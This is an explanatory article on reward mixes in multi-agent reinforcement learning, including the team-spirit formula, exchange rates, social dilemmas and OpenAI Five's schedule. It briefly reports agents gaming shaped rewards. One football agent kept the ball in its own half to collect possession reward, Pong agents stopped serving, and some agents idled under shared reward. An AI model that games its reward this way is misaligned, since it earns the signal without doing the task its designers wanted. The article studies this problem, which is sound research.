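# Mixing individual and team reward in multi-agent training, and the behaviour it selects

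## Training several agents at once, and whose reward counts

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to train teams of video-game players, groups of robots and, more recently, teams of language models. Each agent learns from a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. The designer can reward each agent for its own results, reward every agent for the team's results, or combine the two. Any rule for combining them is a *reward mix*. The choice matters because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, which may not be the behaviour the designer wanted.

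### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a program that observes its environment and picks actions. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability to each available action. After every action, the agent receives a new observation and a reward. One complete run, such as a match, is called an episode.

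An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would play most games badly. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, writes the return from step t as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild incentive to be quick. With γ = 0 it takes no account of anything beyond the next reward.

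Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, and the learning algorithm adds up the return that followed each action. It then adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Most versions first subtract a baseline, roughly the return the agent could have expected from that situation anyway, so that an action gains probability only if it turned out better than usual. Take a choice between two actions, A and B, and let p be the probability that the policy picks A. In the simplest case the average push towards A is proportional to

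p(1 − p)(Q_A − Q_B)

where Q_A and Q_B are the expected returns of the two actions. The policy drifts towards whichever action has the higher expected return. A single episode, however, gives only one noisy sample of that return. The noise can be severe: Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, note that it drastically slows REINFORCE, the most basic method of this kind. A reward scheme can therefore fail by pointing the policy in the wrong direction, or by pointing in the right direction through so much noise that the agent hardly learns.

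### Several learners in one environment

The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*. At each step, every agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the current state and all the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward of agent i at step h as r_{i,h}(s, **a**), where s is the state and **a** is the list of everyone's actions. The subscript i means that agents can have different rewards, while **a** makes each agent's reward depend on what the others do. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same model for language-model agents.

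The best policy for one agent thus depends on the other agents' policies. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the games company Electronic Arts, where the researchers trained players for a simplified sports simulator. In two-a-side matches, an agent with a scripted team-mate learned to chase the ball and shoot. They then trained a second agent beside the first, with the same reward function, and it became a defender that won the ball back and passed it forward. Training is even harder when all the agents learn at once, because each agent's past experience was with team-mates and opponents that have since changed.

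A common source of opponents is *self-play*, in which agents train against current or past copies of themselves, so the opposition improves along with the learner. A fixed opponent does not improve. When Zhao and colleagues trained one agent against a frozen rival, it scored 86% of the goals, but they cautioned that it might have overfitted to a predictable opponent. Self-play can also offer too narrow a range of opponents, since copies of one agent tend to play alike. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes a gradual move in competitive games from self-play to populations of different agents, partly to make agents robust to unfamiliar opponents.

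Designers commonly give two opposing sides a *zero-sum reward*, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. This leaves largely open how to divide rewards among the members of one side.

### Bare results and shaped rewards

The most faithful reward for a match is its result, but agents that start from random play may almost never get a good result. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduces a football simulator with two ready-made rewards. The simpler one gives +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. To get the +1, an untrained agent has to get past a defence and then beat a goalkeeper, which takes a long run of correct actions with no reward along the way.

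Their alternative is a *shaped reward*, which adds small rewards for useful steps. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal and gives +0.1 the first time the team holds the ball in each. The extra reward can reach +1 in an episode, the same as the reward for one goal. A team that scores from long range also collects the rewards for the regions it skipped, so good long shots are not penalised. Shaping sped up the policy-gradient methods they tested but made little difference to a third algorithm, which learns the values of actions. Against the hardest scripted opponent, only agents trained with the shaped reward achieved a positive goal difference, and they needed 500 million training steps.

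Zhao and colleagues saw a larger effect in one-a-side play. Without reward shaping, their agent scored 22% of the goals. After they added a reward of 0.8 for winning the ball and a penalty of 0.8 for losing it, the agent scored 80%. A different learning algorithm, given the same shaped reward, produced an agent that wandered around its own half with the ball until time ran out. It could keep possession because the scripted opponent never chased the ball there. Shaping speeds up learning by rewarding something other than the final objective, so an agent can learn to collect that reward without pursuing the objective.

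The designer must also decide who receives each reward. In the football system of *Diversity is Strength* (2023), some rewards go to every agent in the team and others only to the agent that completed the task. The amounts range from 2 for a win to 0.0003 for holding the ball, with 1 for a goal and 0.1 for a successful sliding tackle.

### A footballer's choice

*Individual reward*, written ρ_i for agent i, is the training signal an agent gets for its own results alone. *Team reward* is the same for every agent on a team, and is usually the sum or mean of their individual rewards.

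Suppose a striker has the ball in front of goal. A shot has a 10% chance of going in. A pass to a better-placed team-mate leads to a goal 30% of the time, allowing for passes that go astray. A goal is worth 1 to the player who scores it, and nothing else earns reward. The expected rewards are then:

| Reward | If the striker shoots | If the striker passes |
|---|---|---|
| Striker's individual reward | 0.1 | 0 |
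| Team-mate's individual reward | 0 | 0.3 |
| Team reward (sum) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Team reward (mean of the two) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A striker trained on individual reward will learn to shoot from this position, while one trained on team reward will learn to pass, which lets the side score three times as often. Using the mean instead of the sum for team reward halves the figures for both shooting and passing, so passing still earns more. The smaller size does matter, though, when the designer adds the team's mean to the agent's own reward, as the "team spirit" formula does.

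Suppose the team-mate gets the same kind of chance later in the match, with the striker better placed. If both pass, each can expect 0.3 goals. If both shoot, each can expect 0.1. If one shoots and the other passes, the shooter can expect 0.4, made up of 0.1 from its own chance and 0.3 from the pass it receives, and the passer gets nothing. Shooting earns a player 0.1 more than passing whatever the other does, but both do much worse if they both shoot than if they both pass. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all act that way.

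McKee and colleagues placed groups of five agents in a simulated orchard where apples grow back only while others remain nearby, so taking the last apple destroys the patch. Agents trained only on their own reward could not consistently avoid stripping the patches bare. The same agents did no better in a second game, where somebody had to leave the orchard and clean a river before apples would grow.

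### Why designers mix the two

Individual reward gives each agent a clear signal, since whether the striker scores depends heavily on its own actions. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which local, shaped rewards speed up learning but induce selfish behaviour. In one of their examples, robots each earn reward for reaching their own destinations, while the operator judges the system by how many robots arrive per unit of time. A robot's individual reward does not encourage it to give way to another. A designer can adjust the individual reward, for instance by rewarding assists, but then has to think of every useful contribution in advance, including when a player draws a defender away without touching the ball.

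Team reward avoids that work by rewarding the real goal directly. Its weakness is noise, since each agent is also rewarded for what the others did. Suppose the striker plays in a team of eleven, and in each episode the nine players not involved in the move each score with probability 0.2, whatever the striker decides. Passing is still better by 0.2 goals on average. But the striker would need about 320 trials of each action for that difference to be two standard errors above zero, compared with about 30 if the reward excluded the other nine players' goals. Under individual reward, the striker would need about 36 trials of each action to conclude with the same confidence that it should shoot. A policy-gradient method does not run this kind of test, but it has to average over the same noise.

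The underlying problem is *credit assignment*, working out which actions caused a reward. Even with a single agent, this means finding which of its many past actions led to a goal. With a team reward, it also means finding which agent's actions did. An agent that stood still while a team-mate scored gets the same reward as the scorer, which is one way training can produce "lazy agents" that contribute little.

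Noise in a shared reward becomes a bigger problem as the team grows. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared a shared reward with an estimate of each agent's contribution in teams of language models. The estimate's noise was 0.41 times that of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. In teams of nine, copies of an agent trained on one version of the estimate beat otherwise identical copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, a related low-noise signal did not improve training, so the noise in a shared reward may be tolerable for a small team.

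Zhao and colleagues tried something close to the footballer's choice in their two-a-side game, with one learning agent, a scripted team-mate and two scripted opponents. They kept a reward of 1 for scoring and changed the rule for possession:

| Possession reward | Learner's share of goals | Team-mate's share | Opponents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.8 when anyone on the team wins or loses the ball | no useful policy; the team lost | | |
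| ±0.8 when the learner itself wins or loses the ball | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| The same, and −0.8 when the team-mate loses the ball | 20% | 46% | 34% |

The full team reward taught the agent nothing useful, which fits the noise argument. The individual reward produced an attacker focused on scoring. When the reward gave partial weight to the team-mate's results, the agent became a defender that passed, and the team-mate became the main scorer. But the two players' combined share of the goals fell from 74% to 66%. The evidence is thin, because the researchers called the work unfinished, gave only one set of figures for each reward, and had only one agent learning. Still, it shows that a modest change in the reward can sharply alter an agent's role, and that more passing does not necessarily mean better play.

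Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, point out that agents often have to learn their own tasks while contributing to the group, but that existing algorithms were designed for either individual or team reward. Learning became unstable when either reward was rare. Their method learns from both rewards at once. On a task in which a team escorts and protects someone, it performed better and more steadily than a direct adaptation of a standard multi-agent algorithm.

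How much weight should the team's reward carry, and can training find the right weight by itself? When does a mix of individual and team reward produce selfishness, idleness, collusion between supposed opponents or exploitation of simulator flaws, and how strong is the evidence for each?

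## The mixing formula and the trade-offs it sets

The simplest reward mix is a weighted average of an agent's own reward and the mean reward of its team. OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, a system of five agents that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the weight on the team's mean *team spirit* and write it τ:

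r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Here ρ̄ is the mean of the individual rewards ρ_i of all n agents on the team, and r_i is the signal that agent i trains on. Each agent trains on its own reward when τ = 0 and on the team mean when τ = 1. Changing τ redistributes reward among the agents, but the r_i always have the same sum as the ρ_i. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, but started training at a lower value to give each agent a clearer signal.

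### The exchange rate

The *exchange rate* is the total amount that team-mates must gain for an agent to benefit from giving up one unit of its own reward. It is a better guide to how much an agent will learn to give up for its team than the value of τ, which is a poor one.

Suppose an act costs the agent c and gives its team-mates B in total. The first term of the formula falls by (1 − τ)c. The team's total changes by B − c, so the second term changes by τ(B − c)/n. The act raises the agent's training signal if

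τ(B − c)/n > (1 − τ)c

Dividing by c and rearranging gives

B/c > 1 + n(1 − τ)/τ

The right-hand side is the exchange rate. For a team of five it takes these values:

| Team spirit τ | Exchange rate | Trials needed to learn a purely individual skill (τ = 0 needs 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.79 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 |

At τ = 0.5, individual and team reward have equal weight, but training still discourages an act that lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises its team-mates' combined reward by 5. The team's half of the weight is split among all five agents, including the agent itself, so the agent's own reward has a total weight of 0.6 and each team-mate's has a weight of 0.1.

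Larger teams further dilute the weight on each team-mate's reward. At τ = 0.5, the exchange rate is 3 for a pair, 11 for a team of ten and 101 for a team of a hundred. Holding the rate at 2.25 requires τ = 0.62 for a pair, 0.8 for five agents, 0.89 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The striker who gives up a 10% chance of scoring to create a 30% chance for a team-mate faces a ratio of 3, and so learns to pass once τ exceeds 0.5 in a team of two or 0.85 in a team of eleven.

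The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how many more trials an agent needs when rewards are shared. It assumes that the agent is learning a skill that affects only its own reward, such as aiming, and that the agents' individual rewards vary independently and by the same amount. If the exchange rate is E, the agent's own reward has E times the weight of each team-mate's. The n − 1 team-mates then add (n − 1)/E² times as much variance as the agent's own reward, so the number of trials needed to tell a good action from a bad one grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)/E². Between τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.8, the exchange rate falls by more than four fifths, and the agent needs about three quarters more trials. Going from 0.8 to 1 nearly triples the number again. Rewards in a real match are not independent, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show why a designer might stop short of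 τ = 1 or approach it late in training.

### Other notations for the same mix

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, describe sharing by the fraction s of its own reward that an agent keeps. The agent splits the remaining 1 − s equally among the other n − 1 agents. Under the team-spirit formula, an agent keeps 1 − τ directly and gets back τ/n as its share of the mean, so

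s = 1 − τ + τ/n

Full team reward therefore corresponds to s = 1/n, not s = 0. The exchange rate is the weight on the agent's own reward divided by the weight on one team-mate's, or s(n − 1)/(1 − s). Willis and colleagues chose the values of s they tested to give ratios from 20:1 down to 1:1. They used this ratio because their agents typically had to choose between taking a benefit and leaving it for someone else.

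Another common version puts a *prosociality coefficient* λ on the summed reward. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, write it as

r_i = (1 − λ)ρ_i + λ(ρ_1 + … + ρ_n)

The agent's own reward appears in both terms, with weights 1 − λ and λ, so its total weight is always 1. Each team-mate's reward has weight λ, so the exchange rate is 1/λ. In terms of team spirit τ, λ = τ/(n − (n − 1)τ).

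For five agents, the notations line up as follows:

| τ | s | λ | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

A coefficient of 0.5 thus means an exchange rate of 6 if it is a τ, 4 if it is an s and 2 if it is a λ, so readers need to convert coefficients from different papers before comparing them. Not every scheme can be converted. Social Value Orientation, for example, which McKee and colleagues used in their orchard and river games, describes the balance between own and others' reward as an angle.

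The λ version has a counterpart in biology. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, support their linear model with Hamilton's rule, which predicts that an animal will help another when the benefit times their relatedness exceeds the cost. Relatedness corresponds to λ. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5 and so an exchange rate of 2, which a team of five agents would match at τ = 0.83.

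### Mean and sum

The sum of a team's rewards is n times the mean, and although both favour the same policy, the difference in size affects learning. A larger reward produces larger adjustments to the network unless the algorithm rescales them. It also outweighs any fixed extra term, such as the small bonus that many algorithms give for trying varied actions. In a team of five, raising λ from 0 to 1 multiplies the total reward by five, whereas raising τ leaves it unchanged. Comparing several values of λ without rescaling therefore varies the overall size of the reward as well as the mix of individual and team reward.

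The difference also appears inside OpenAI Five's reward. Berner and colleagues gave "Solo" rewards to one hero, the character that an agent controls, and "Team" rewards to all five. A hero's death subtracts 1 from that hero's reward. The death of the courier, a unit that carries items to the players, subtracts 2 from every hero's reward. At τ = 0, an agent loses twice as much from the courier's death as from its own hero's. At τ = 1, the formula divides the penalty for a hero's death among the five agents, so each loses only 0.2, but each still loses 2 for the courier, which is ten times as much. Raising team spirit in such a system makes agents share their individual rewards and also makes those rewards smaller relative to the ones they already had in common.

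### The public goods game

The public goods game is a standard social dilemma that is simple enough to solve exactly. Each of n players starts with $1 and contributes any part of it to a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by k, a number between 1 and n, and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing.

With five players and k = 2, each contributed dollar returns $0.40 to every player. Each player ends with $2 if everybody contributes and keeps $1 if nobody does. A free rider among four contributors ends with $2.60, while the contributors get $1.60 each. Giving a dollar always leaves the giver $0.60 worse off, so players who care only about their own payoff contribute nothing.

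Now let the players share rewards, each keeping a fraction s. An extra dollar contributed costs the giver 1 and returns k/n to everyone. The giver keeps s of its own net change, k/n − 1, and receives a total of (1 − s)k/n from the other players' gains. Its signal changes by

s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s

Contributing therefore increases a player's mixed reward if s is below k/n, the condition Willis and colleagues give. In the example, s must be below 0.4, so τ must be above 0.75. The exchange rate gives the same answer, since the dollar costs its giver 0.6 and brings the others 1.6. With ten players and the same multiplier, τ must exceed 0.89.

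The best choice switches from contributing nothing to contributing everything at the threshold, so a small change in the mix can have a large effect if it crosses the threshold and has none otherwise. Willis and colleagues also describe a version with an intermediate step, where the first part of each contribution earns a higher multiplier than the rest. Suppose five players can each contribute up to a dollar, with the first half-dollar tripled and the remainder multiplied by 1.5. They will give nothing if s is above 0.6, half a dollar if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the full dollar if it is below 0.3. Correctly trained agents can therefore cooperate only partially because that is the best response to their reward.

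### The selfishness level

Game theorists studied this kind of threshold before machine-learning researchers did. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a multiple α of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The self-interest level s*, which researchers have since measured for learning agents in simulated commons, derives from this idea.

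To calculate it, Apt and Schäfer take a best outcome and list every change of strategy that would benefit the player who makes it. For each change, they divide the player's gain by the group's loss and call the result the "appeal factor". The largest appeal factor is the α needed to remove every player's incentive to deviate from that outcome. If the game has several suitable best outcomes, the selfishness level is the smallest α that any of them needs. In the five-player public goods game with k = 2, a player who withholds a dollar gains 0.6 and costs the group 1, so the level is 0.6.

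They also prove that the various formulas for altruism are interchangeable. One of these, which they trace to a 2008 model of traffic by Po-An Chen and David Kempe, is equivalent to the team-spirit formula with τ = αn/(1 + αn). With five players, an α of 0.6 gives τ = 0.75, as before. In terms of α, the exchange rate is 1 + 1/α.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level, which means that the best outcome is an equilibrium only at τ = 1. Apt and Schäfer's examples include the tragedy of the commons, in which users overexploit a shared resource, and Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Near the group's optimum in such games, a player that exceeds its share by a small amount ε gains in proportion to ε but reduces the group's total only in proportion to ε², so the appeal factor grows without limit as ε shrinks. Because small excesses do little damage, a τ somewhat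 below 1 can still bring the group close to its best total.

The calculation also assumes that players cannot opt out of sharing. In *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018) let agents in simulated markets of 10 to 100 producers choose how much of their reward to give away. Total reward rose with the number of sharers, but agents that kept everything earned more than the sharers around them. A designer who trains the whole team can avoid this second dilemma, over whether to share, by imposing the mix.

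### From competition to cooperation in Pong

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early experiment on how behaviour changes between the two extremes. Two agents learned to play the video game Pong against each other, each controlling one paddle and seeing only the screen. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action. A player who missed the ball always received −1. The researchers varied the scorer's reward from +1, the usual zero-sum game, down to −1, where both players lose equally whenever the ball goes out.

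The lower half of that range is a reward mix. Suppose a player's individual reward is −1 for missing the ball and 0 otherwise. Adding λ times the other player's reward gives the scorer −λ, so a scoring reward of −0.5 is the same as λ = 0.5, or τ = 0.67 for two players. With a positive scoring reward, each player is rewarded when the other misses, which no τ between 0 and 1 can produce.

| Reward for scoring | Equivalent τ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
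|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | none | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | none | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | none | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | none | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.86 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Cooperation increased abruptly. Rallies lengthened only slightly up to τ = 0.67, then became more than sixty times as long at τ = 0.86. In the longest rallies, both paddles stayed at the top edge of the screen, where the occasional random move could push them in only one direction, and hit the ball straight across. The agents did not find this arrangement every time, and the spread in rally length was about as large as the average.

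Serving changed at a different setting of the mix, once scoring brought no positive reward. After each point, the scorer has to press a button to put the ball back in play, which takes about 400 frames with random presses alone. The agents stopped choosing to serve because play could only bring penalties. The designers wanted long rallies, but when the reward consists only of penalties, agents do just as well by not playing.

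The averages come from ten games between one trained pair for each reward, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs. The 2015 runs also changed both the overall size of the rewards and the balance between them. The journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), reports that the jump still appeared at −0.75 after the researchers rescaled the rewards to equal strength. They point out that an endless rally is the best outcome for both players whenever scoring carries any penalty. But a player who cannot keep a rally going does better to score and take the smaller penalty than to miss and take the larger one. The τ at which cooperation appears can therefore depend on how skilled the agents are.

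### Efficient outcomes that no weighting favours

Ivanov and colleagues note that linear mixes cannot find some efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no agent could do better without another doing worse. On a graph of two agents' returns, with one on each axis, the efficient outcomes form a line from upper left to lower right, called the Pareto front.

A linear mix ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of individual and team reward. Outcomes with the same sum lie on a straight line, and the best outcome is the last one this line touches as it slides outwards across the set of possible outcomes. If the front bulges outwards, changing the weights tilts the line and moves the last point of contact along the front. If the front sags inwards between two ends, the line always touches one of the ends last, so no choice of weights selects a point in the sag.

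Suppose two agents can achieve returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), all of which are efficient. With weights w and 1 − w, the first two outcomes are worth 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is always 5 or more, while the third is always worth 4. So no τ makes (4, 4) the preferred outcome of either agent or of the team, though two separate learners might still end up there if neither could gain by changing alone. This limit matters when the agents cannot take turns between the extremes, since taking turns would give them an average of 5 each.

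Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained only on the group's average arrival time, which would wait at a crossroads indefinitely if that let enough others through. In the numerical example, (4, 4) would score highest under a reward based on the worst-off agent. They found that such a reward can work if it uses the minimum of the agents' expected long-run returns. Taking the minimum at every step is too strict, because two agents that alternate in earning 1 would score 0 at each step even though their totals are equal. A linear mix has the practical advantage that its expected return splits into an individual part and a team part, which an algorithm can learn separately.

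### When more sharing lowers efficiency

It seems natural to expect that agents with a higher τ will do at least as well as a group. Congestion games are a counterexample. In these games, players choose among resources such as roads, and each resource gets slower as more players use it. Take two drivers and three roads. Road A causes a delay of 5 per driver using it, road B a delay of 2 and road C a delay of 3, so that two drivers on road B each lose 4. Driver 1 can use A or B, and driver 2 can use B or C. The delays for driver 1 and driver 2 are:

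| | Driver 2 takes B | Driver 2 takes C |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 takes A | 5 and 2 (total 7) | 5 and 3 (total 8) |
| Driver 1 takes B | 4 and 4 (total 8) | 2 and 3 (total 5) |

Selfish drivers reach the best outcome because driver 1 prefers B whatever driver 2 does, and driver 2 then prefers C. Suppose instead that τ is 2/3 or more, and that driver 1 starts on A and driver 2 on B. Moving to B would cut driver 1's delay by 1 but add 2 to driver 2's, so driver 1 stays on A. Driver 2 stays on B because moving to C would only lengthen its own journey. The total delay remains 7, although it would fall to 5 if both moved. The best outcome is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

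Chen and colleagues explain the general pattern in the same way. A change of route affects many other players, and an altruistic player gives more weight to those effects, so more arrangements become stable, both good and bad. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) gives bounds that Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 for games in which delay rises linearly with traffic. Total delay in the worst stable arrangement can reach 2.5 times the lowest possible total when players are selfish, and 3 times when they weigh everyone's delay equally (τ = 1).

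These are worst cases. If the two drivers in the example started by picking roads at random and learned from the team's delay, they would drift towards the good outcome, and would get stuck in the bad one only if they started close to it. The result also depends on the type of game. Caragiannis and colleagues found that when every player picks one road from the same set, τ = 1 makes every stable arrangement optimal. Chen and colleagues show that sharing also helps when there are very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic. With linear delays, the worst case then improves steadily from 4/3 of the lowest total delay under selfishness to the optimum under full altruism.

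That improvement assumes every driver is equally altruistic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) considers roads shared by fully altruistic traffic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and fully selfish human commuters. In the class of networks Brown analyses, the worst-case harm from adding altruists is greatest when they make up half the traffic, and disappears as their share approaches 0% or 100%. An agent trained with a high τ may therefore help a team of similar agents but worsen outcomes among agents trained on individual reward.

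## Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI coined the term "team spirit" while building OpenAI Five. Its posts and paper from 2018 and 2019 are the fullest account of designers choosing a reward mix for a large system and changing it during training. They include skill ratings for agents trained at several values of τ. Their descriptions of teamwork come mostly from players and engineers who watched the matches, and nobody counted how often an agent helped a team-mate.

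### The game and the five agents

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy along three paths, or lanes. Heroes collect gold, much of it by killing creeps, and spend it on items that make them stronger. The players on a team win or lose together, but they draw on the same limited supply of gold.

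A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which each agent picks about 20,000 actions. OpenAI trained the agents by self-play, with 80% of games against their latest version and 20% against older ones.

Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes, with an extra input identifying each copy's hero. Since the copies had identical parameters, every training update applied to all of them. The copies could still compete with one another, because each hero earned its own reward.

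When OpenAI (2018) announced the system in June, it said that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel and that team spirit controlled teamwork. Irpan (2018), a researcher outside the project, was at first surprised that a single number could be enough. He was less surprised after considering that every agent received detailed data about everything its team could see, including its team-mates. For example, if a team-mate had just lost mana, the energy that powers spells, and one of its spells had become temporarily unavailable, it had evidently cast that spell.

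The copies were later connected more directly as well. A network diagram that OpenAI (2018) dated August 6 includes a step that pools data across players. Berner and colleagues write that in the final system, this step compared a quarter of each copy's processed observations and passed the largest values to all five. Most of that data was already the same for every hero, but the exceptions included each hero's previous action. Good coordination in OpenAI Five therefore had at least two possible sources, the shared reward and the shared information.

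### "Solo" and "Team" rewards

Winning was worth 5 to each hero. OpenAI added shaped rewards for things that human players generally consider good. These are some of the main "Solo" and "Team" rewards that Berner and colleagues list:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Team |
| Destroying an outermost enemy tower | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Team |
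| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | Solo |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | Solo |
| Regaining all of the hero's health | 2 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes become so powerful late in a match that training would otherwise have concentrated on the closing stages. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward.

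Team spirit then redistributed the rewards within the team. Leaving aside the adjustments for time and for the enemy's reward, 100 gold is worth 0.6 to the hero that earns it. At τ = 0.3, that hero keeps 70% of the 0.6, or 0.42. It also gets 30% of the team mean of 0.12, or 0.036, for a total of 0.456. Each team-mate gets 0.036.

| τ | Reward to the hero that earns 100 gold | Reward to each team-mate | Gold a hero must earn to match its reward for one outer tower |
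|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 375 |
| 0.3 | 0.456 | 0.036 | 493 |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.096 | 1,042 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1,875 |

As with the courier penalty, sharing leaves the tower reward unchanged but shrinks the value of a hero's own gold. Higher team spirit therefore encouraged heroes to leave their creeps and join an attack on a tower, even if they placed no value on a team-mate's gold. OpenAI also rescaled rewards by their typical size, but this did not change the balance between gold and towers. Differences in behaviour between values of τ in this system may thus partly reflect how much heroes prioritised towers over gold.

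### Why training started with low team spirit

A low τ gives a clearer signal for basic fighting skills, which Berner and colleagues attribute to lower *gradient variance*. Gradient variance is the extent to which chance events change the direction of the network's updates from one batch of play to the next.

The designers valued the final blow on a creep at about 0.4 in total. Suppose a hero lands one just as a team-mate dies on the other side of the map. At τ = 0 the hero gets 0.4. At τ = 1 it gets 0.08 for the creep and −0.2 for the death, a net loss of 0.12. At τ = 0.3 it gets 0.304 − 0.06, or 0.244, which still clearly rewards the blow. The return also includes several minutes of later rewards, so at high τ much of it comes from events the hero had no part in.

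A side experiment at OpenAI showed that agents can still learn from a fully shared signal. Berner and colleagues removed all the smaller rewards and trained a team only on whether it won or lost. All five heroes receive the same reward for the result, so τ has no effect on it. The team learned far more slowly than with the usual rewards, but it consistently beat a scripted opponent. It seemed weak early in matches but had learned to coordinate the later fights.

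### Three schedules

OpenAI's accounts give different schedules for team spirit (τ). In the June 2018 announcement, τ rises from 0 to 1 over training. Berner and colleagues give 0.3 to 1.0 for the run that later beat the world champions. Both may be right, because the announcement described the system as of June 6, and the run in the paper began on June 30. According to Stockhead's *Bill Gates hails huge milestone for AI*, OpenAI engineer Christy Dennison also described agents that "start out completely selfish", which fits a start at 0.

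The main run lasted ten months, and its designers changed settings along the way, usually when improvement stalled. They could not practically test each change separately, and they did not claim their choices were the best.

In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, with the final version of the code and a simpler schedule. It started at τ = 0.3. After 13 days they began raising τ to 0.8 over a day or two, which lowered the exchange rate from 12.7 to 2.25. They planned to raise τ to 1.0 later, but Rerun reached the original's skill before that step was due. It eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, after training with about a fifth of the computing power.

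Full team reward was therefore not necessary to play at the level of the world champions. But Rerun does not show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because it also had the advantage of training on the final version of the game from the start, without the many changes of rules and network that the original went through. OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions the following April. OpenAI attributed that improvement to eight times as much training compute, not to the reward mix.

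### Testing different values of τ

In their one direct comparison of team spirit values, Berner and colleagues trained separate agents at fixed values of τ and tracked their TrueSkill, a rating calculated from wins and losses against a pool of reference agents. Random play rates 0, a simple scripted player about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions 254. An agent rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80% of their games.

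For each agent, the researchers counted how many network updates it needed to reach ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175, and compared this with a standard run at τ = 0.3. The agent with τ = 0 learned fastest at first. The agents at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the agent at 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The researchers hypothesised that τ = 1.0 would be best later in training, because it optimises what they actually wanted, but they did not test this.

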